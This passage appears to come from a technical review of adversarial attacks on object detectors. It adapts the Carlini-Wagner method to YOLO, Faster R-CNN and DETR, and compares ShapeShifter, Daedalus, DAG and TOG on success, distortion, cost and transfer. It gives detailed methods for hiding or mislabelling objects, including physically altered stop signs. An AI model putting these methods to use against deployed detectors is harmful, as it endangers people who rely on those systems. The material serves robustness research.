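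Each adversarial image also needs two controls with the same L2 distance, one with Gaussian noise and one with a C&W change made for another image. The first shows how much damage a change of that size does by itself, and the second shows how much an attack's texture does when it isn't fitted to the image. Comparing C&W with PGD and dispersion reduction, scaled to the same distance, would show whether any weaker transfer from C&W comes from the direction of its changes or only from their smaller size. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* found that less noticeable changes tend to transfer worse, so a comparison without matched distances would favour attacks that make more noticeable changes.

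Further comparisons could help explain why the images fail to fool a detector when they do fail. Resizing the images and running the original classifier on them again would measure the effect of resolution. Attacking a classifier with the same backbone as the detector, before and after the backbone is trained on boxes, would measure the effect of the new weights. Counting missed, mislabelled and false detections at a fixed score threshold would show which kinds of error account for any fall in mAP.

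By the earlier estimate, 9,000 steps on each of 5,000 images take about 20 hours for ResNet-50 on one GPU, so testing five values of κ would take a manageable 100 hours or so. If C&W at κ = 0 lowered mAP by the same amount as noise, the smallest C&W changes would have no special effect on detectors. If the gap between C&W and noise then widened as κ rose, a larger margin would be helping the attack transfer from classifiers to detectors.

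## The same method aimed directly at an object detector

An attacker who has a detector's gradients can lower its mAP almost to zero, sometimes with changes about as small as those C&W needs against a classifier. But the attacks described here use only parts of the C&W objective, so their results don't establish how well C&W itself would work against detectors.

### From one margin to many boxes

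Against a classifier, C&W has to make one margin positive, but YOLOv3 outputs 10,647 candidate boxes for a 416 by 416 pixel image, each with its own scores. How the attacker must change them depends on the goal. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four goals: hiding objects, adding false ones, mislabelling objects, and slowing the detector down by making it output many extra boxes.

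Hiding an object requires pushing the score of every box that covers it below the threshold. Inventing an object requires raising only one box above the threshold, and the attacker can use the box whose score is already closest. Mislabelling an object requires raising a box with the new label above the threshold and pushing all boxes with the old label below it. The old boxes must be removed separately because non-maximum suppression usually handles each class on its own, so a box with the new label doesn't suppress them.

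Suppose three boxes of 100 by 100 pixels cover a dog. Box A fits exactly and scores 0.90, box B lies 10 pixels to the right and scores 0.85, and box C lies 20 pixels to the right and scores 0.70. With a score threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.5, suppression keeps A and deletes the other two. If an attack pushes only A below the threshold, suppression keeps B instead. If the attack also pushes B below it, C remains and still counts as a correct detection, because its IoU with the dog's true box is 0.67. The attack therefore has to push all three scores below 0.5 to hide the dog.

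A direct adaptation of C&W would therefore add up one penalty per box. If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit behind box i's score for "dog" and τ is the score threshold, the attacker minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_i \max\Big(Z(x')_i - \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The three scores correspond to logits of 2.20, 1.73 and 0.85, and a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, so with κ = 0 the penalty starts at their sum, 4.78. The cut-off matters more here than it does for a classifier. Without it, the search could lower A's logit to −5 and bring the total down to −2.4 while B and C are still detected.

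The extra change needed depends on how similar the boxes' gradients are. In the linear example, closing one gap takes a distance of 0.6. If three boxes each have that gap and share one gradient, 0.6 is enough for all of them. If their gradients are at right angles, the distance is 0.6 × √3, or 1.04. Overlapping boxes on one object use many of the same features, so they are probably closer to the first case, while boxes on objects far apart in the image are closer to the second.

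Averaging the penalties instead of adding them increases the c that the attack needs. If 299 of 300 boxes are already below the threshold, an average gives the last box 1/300 of the weight it would have in a sum, so the smallest sufficient c in the linear example rises from 0.12 to 36.

The set of boxes can also change during the search. YOLOv3 always outputs the same grid of candidates, so the attacker can include them all, and a box's penalty starts to count if its score rises above the threshold. Faster R-CNN selects new proposals whenever the image changes, and the selection has no usable gradient. Even if an attack fools every proposal from the original image, the altered image may produce new ones that the detector classifies correctly.

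For DETR, the sum would have one term for each prediction, and the attacker would raise the "no object" logit in each of them.

### Margins and score thresholds

In the hiding formula, κ is the distance below the score threshold, in logits, rather than the lead over the other classes. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 0, the search can stop when the dog's boxes score just under 0.5, and they reappear if the threshold is lowered to 0.3. Setting κ to 3 brings the scores down to 0.047.

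*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) shows an example with YOLOv8, a more recent one-stage detector. After the attack, YOLOv8 detected nothing in the picture at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.25 it still detected objects, though inaccurately.

In a mislabelling attack, the target class may lead the other classes and still score too low for the new label to appear. A Faster R-CNN trained on COCO chooses among 80 classes and "background". With κ = 0, the target can come first with a probability barely above 1/81, or 1.2%, which is below any ordinary detection threshold. A lead of ln 80, about 4.4, guarantees a probability of at least 0.5, even if the other 80 options all tie. In YOLO, no class margin can guarantee a visible box, because the detector multiplies the class probability by a separate objectness score. For example,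 a class probability of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 give a final score of 0.45.

### ShapeShifter and Daedalus

Two attacks borrow directly from C&W. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, altered a stop sign to fool a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. They minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(x',t)\Big] + c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

where Lᵢ is a classification loss for proposal i, and the expectation covers random backgrounds, sizes and rotations of the sign. At each step they let the detector choose its proposals, then held these fixed while computing the gradient.

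The attack keeps C&W's tanh variables and squared L2 distance but drops the logit margin and κ. The constant c now multiplies the distance, so a smaller c allows a larger change. Chen and colleagues chose c by hand, between 0.002 and 0.01. With their pixel values running from −1 to 1, this range corresponds to 125 down to 25 in C&W's form, although the losses are too different for a close comparison. They call the signs made with a smaller c "high confidence", a term again unrelated to κ.

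The changes to the signs are large and obvious. Chen and colleagues photographed each printed sign from 15 positions. With the weaker changes, the detector missed or mislabelled the "person" version in 2 photographs, the "sports ball" version in 8 and the untargeted version in 8. With the stronger changes, those counts rose to 14, 14 and 11. They left the white lettering alone because changing it enough to fool the detector made the sign hard for people to recognize. The changes had to work after printing and from different distances and angles, so these results are weak evidence of the smallest change that works on a digital image.

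The score threshold also affects the results. Chen and colleagues counted detections scoring 0.3 or higher, instead of the usual 0.5, and described this as stricter for the attacker. The lower threshold does make hiding the sign harder, but it makes producing a chosen label easier. The strong "person" sign produced a "person" detection in 13 of 15 photographs, but four of those detections scored between 0.41 and 0.49. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rate would drop from 87% to 60%.

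Daedalus stays closer to the original method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, kept the L2 term, the tanh variables and the binary search for c, but replaced the penalty with one that makes YOLOv3 report huge numbers of false objects. For box i with score sᵢ, width wᵢ and height hᵢ in an image of size W by H, the penalty is the average of

$$(s_i - 1)^2 + \Big(\frac{w_i h_i}{W H}\Big)^2$$

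over the boxes of each attacked class. The first part keeps the scores high. The second shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so non-maximum suppression treats them as separate objects and keeps them. On 100 COCO images, the number of boxes that YOLOv3 reported rose from 812 to 286,469.

Wang and colleagues also tried to minimise the overlaps between boxes directly. The 10,647 boxes form 57 million possible pairs, and this version of the attack took 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 for the version that only shrinks the boxes. It also succeeded less often.

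The confidence setting in Daedalus, γ, is the fraction by which the penalty must fall. With γ = 0.3, a penalty that starts at 0.8 must reach 0.56. Unlike C&W's penalty, Daedalus's has no cut-off, so it continues to influence the perturbation after the attack has met its goal. The table gives results on ten images per setting. The published distortions far exceed 720, the maximum L2 distance for an image of this size with pixel values from 0 to 1, so they are probably squared distances. The last two columns are based on that assumption.

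| γ | Success | Published mean distortion | L2 distance | Spread over all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 131 | 11.4 | 4 levels |
| 0.3 | 100% | 97 | 9.8 | 3.5 levels |
| 0.5 | 100% | 345 | 18.6 | 6.6 levels |
| 0.7 | 70% | 1,835 | 42.8 | 15 levels |
| 0.9 | 40% | 14,391 | 120 | 42 levels |

The distortion is lower at γ = 0.3 than at 0.1, which suggests that ten images are too few for exact comparisons. Even the smallest of these distortions is about seven times what C&W needed per pixel value for a random ImageNet target, but Daedalus has a harder task because it alters thousands of boxes at once. A high γ also gives the attacker little extra benefit on the detector under attack, where mAP was already 0 once γ passed 0.2.

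### Logit differences over proposals

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the attack in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, has the penalty most like C&W's. It assigns each proposal n a random wrong label tₙ in place of the correct label lₙ and minimises the sum of logit differences

$$\sum_n \big[Z_n(x')_{l_n} - Z_n(x')_{t_n}\big]$$

DAG has no distance term, no c and no κ. Each step follows the gradient, scaled so that the largest change to any pixel value is half a brightness level. DAG drops a proposal from the sum once the detector misclassifies it, much like a cut-off at κ = 0. Any wrong label is enough, so the random label only sets the direction. If a "cat" proposal that should become "truck" turns into "dog", DAG drops it, whereas C&W would continue toward "truck".

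DAG attacks many more proposals than the detector would normally use, so that the attack also works on new ones. Raising the IoU limit for suppression from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to 3,000. For boxes 100 pixels wide, a limit of 0.7 removes neighbours within about 18 pixels of a higher-scoring box, while 0.9 removes only those within about 5. Any new proposal is then likely to lie within a few pixels of one that the attack has already made the detector misclassify. From this larger set, DAG keeps the proposals that overlap a real object and give its class a score above 0.1.

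The attack lowered the mAP of one Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 58.70% to 3.61%. Three other versions, with different backbones or training data, fell to between 1.95% and 5.92%. In a control test, shuffling the rows and columns of each change before adding it to the image left the first model's mAP at 58.33%, so almost all of the drop came from the pattern of the change rather than its size. The search took an average of 47 steps on that model, and it failed to converge within 150 steps for fewer than 1% of images.

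### Attacks on the whole training loss

A detector's training loss already combines object scores, class labels and box positions, so an attacker can use it directly. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) does this with a ten-step PGD-style attack that may change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. To hide objects, the attack lowers the loss computed as if the image contained no objects. To mislabel objects, it lowers the loss for the same boxes with wrong classes, either the second most likely or the least likely. To invent objects, it raises the loss for the detector's original output. The table gives the mAP on PASCAL VOC.

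| Detector | No attack | Hide | Invent | Mislabel, second most likely | Mislabel, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |

Hiding objects lowered mAP more on YOLOv3 than on SSD. YOLOv3 has a separate objectness score for each box, and lowering that one score may be easier than lowering every class score at once. With a fixed budget, targeting the least likely class did more damage in every case than targeting the second most likely. A minimum-norm attack would normally need a larger change to reach the least likely class.

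Pham and colleagues also raise the training loss, but they change only the pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports. They update those boxes at every step and can stop at a chosen level of distortion. The attack took 90 steps on a picture with separate objects and 580 on one in which an orange's box lay inside a person's. Two pictures are weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction the three-box example would suggest.

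None of these attacks is C&W itself:

| Attack | Tanh variables | How it limits the change | What it pushes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Yes | Squared L2 term, c set by hand | Classification loss, averaged over proposals |
| Daedalus, L2 version | Yes | L2 term, search for c | Box scores and box sizes |
| DAG | No | Small steps, stops when all proposals are wrong | Logit differences, summed over proposals |
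| TOG | No | L∞ budget | Training loss |
| Distortion-aware attack | No | Stops at a set distortion or success rate | Training loss, inside boxes only |

When the attacker has full access to the model, two-stage detectors are at most slightly harder to fool than one-stage detectors. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* reports that untargeted TOG left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 2.64%, compared with 0.43% to 0.86% for four one-stage detectors. Pham and colleagues reduced the mAP of all eight of their detectors to 0.3% or less.

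They also claim that DAG works on one-stage detectors and largely fails on two-stage ones, where mAP falls only from 70.10% to 64.00%. The columns for the two detector types are probably swapped, because DAG needs region proposals, which one-stage detectors lack, and it nearly disabled Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, in its original tests. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack. The proposed reason is that two-stage detectors' features depend on smaller areas of the image, but this would help mainly against changes confined to a small patch.

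### The size of the change and its cost

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* compares several attacks on the same Faster R-CNN, which had an mAP of 67.37% without an attack. RAP, another attack on region proposals, targets their object scores and positions. The L2 distances in the table are converted from published per-pixel values for images of 600 by 600 pixels. The DAG distance is especially rough because the source gives only one significant digit.

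| Attack | mAP | Seconds per image | Largest change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 levels | about 21 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 levels | about 0.7 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 levels | about 3.6 |

TOG and DAG do similar damage, but TOG's L2 distance is about 30 times as large. TOG moves nearly every pixel value by a full step in each iteration, while DAG changes pixel values in proportion to the gradient and stops attacking each proposal once it is misclassified. DAG's change averages about 0.2 brightness levels per pixel value, compared with 0.5 for C&W with a random ImageNet target. Fooling a detector therefore doesn't seem to require a much larger change than fooling a classifier, at least when any wrong output is enough.

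However, DAG's changes may not survive in an ordinary image file. In the same comparison, DAG altered about half the pixels. If each had changed by at least one whole brightness level, the L2 distance would have been at least 1.6, so the measured images almost certainly contained fractional levels. Rounding these to whole levels when saving the file could erase much of the change.

TOG's running times give a rough estimate of C&W's. Ten TOG steps took about 1.5 seconds on Faster R-CNN and just under 1 second on YOLOv3. At that rate, the 9,000 steps of Carlini's sample script would take 23 minutes per image on Faster R-CNN and 14 on YOLOv3, and the full 90,000 steps would take hours. Daedalus took 22 minutes on YOLOv3, which is in the same range. Running 9,000 steps on each of the 5,000 COCO validation images would take 80 days with Faster R-CNN on one such GPU, although newer hardware and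 batching would shorten this.

Published times for the same attack vary a lot. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which DAG, RAP and Daedalus took from one minute to more than ten minutes per image, far longer than the 8 seconds for DAG in the table. An attacker can save time during the attack by computing the change in advance. Chow and colleagues spent eight hours computing a single change that hides objects in any image, and applying it then took about a thousandth of a second. The precomputed change was less effective, leaving YOLOv3 with an mAP of 14.16% and SSD512 with 46.17%.

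### Transfer between detectors

DAG's changes transfer well to a retrained copy of the same detector and poorly to other designs. Images made for the Faster R-CNN with the ZFNet backbone lowered mAP from 61.07% to 22.15% on a copy trained with additional data. The two detectors' training sets overlapped, but mAP also fell from 56.03% to 25.40% on a copy trained on entirely different images. A Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone lost only about 3 points (69.14% to 66.01%), and R-FCN, another two-stage detector, lost about 2 (78.06% to 75.87%).

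A shared backbone design can matter more than a shared task. Images made to fool a VGG16 segmentation network, which labels every pixel, lowered the VGG16 Faster R-CNN from 68.88% to 56.33%, a larger drop than images made for the ZFNet detector caused.

TOG's results seem to contradict this. Faster R-CNN and both SSD models have VGG16 backbones, yet images made for the first barely affected the others:

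| Made for | YOLOv3 (Darknet) | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet) | 0.56 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| SSD300 | 56.87 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 | 56.21 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |

Resolution explains part of this. The Faster R-CNN images were 600 pixels wide, and SSD300 shrinks them to half that. Running the same Faster R-CNN at 300 pixels raised its mAP under attack from 2.64% to 50.15%, while enlarging the images to 800 pixels left it at 3.86%. Resizing weakened DAG more because its changes were smaller. Under DAG, mAP recovered to 62.89% at 300 pixels, close to the 65.33% without an attack, and to 13.75% at 800. A C&W attack that minimises the L2 distance would probably have the same weakness.

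Pham and colleagues report much stronger transfer on COCO, including to a detector with a Swin transformer backbone. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8x are the smallest and largest versions of YOLOv8.

| Made for | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.04 | 40.02 | 27.90 | 22.90 | 32.47 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.06 | 29.52 | 13.57 | 10.69 | 17.22 |
| YOLOv8x | 1.42 | 0.05 | 5.32 | 3.58 | 8.57 |
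| Faster R-CNN | 3.86 | 13.96 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 12.70 |
| Swin-T | 2.98 | 14.50 | 11.30 | 8.70 | 0.10 |

Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both have ResNet-50 backbones here, and images made for the first nearly disable the second. But two features of the experiment make transfer look stronger in general. First, the experiment discards every box that scores below 0.5, so a box that drops from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a complete miss. Second, the attack changes the image more when the detector is larger. In one example, the correlation between the original and altered images was 0.9996 for YOLOv8n and 0.9436 for YOLOv8x. If the change is unrelated to the image's content and the image's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels, those correlations correspond to average changes of about 2 and 21 levels. Pham and colleagues attribute the transfer to the larger model producing more general changes,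 but without a noise control, the size of the change explains it equally well.

The large, visible changes to the stop signs transferred unevenly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven, and six of them found the stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted version. The "person" version fooled a Faster R-CNN with a different, larger backbone in 14 of 15 photographs, but it fooled an SSD with the same type of backbone as the attacked model in only 4.

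As with classifiers, attacking several detectors together works better than attacking one. Adding the DAG changes for a ZFNet and a VGG16 detector lowered R-FCN's accuracy from 78.06% to 67.25%, while a shuffled version of the sum left it at 77.71%. The DAG paper suggests that changes made for different designs are roughly orthogonal, so each keeps its effect when they are added together. If so, raising κ on a single detector would do little for transfer to another design. Wang and colleagues averaged the Daedalus penalty over YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet and produced images that made all three report many false boxes, though the attack had access to the gradients of all three.
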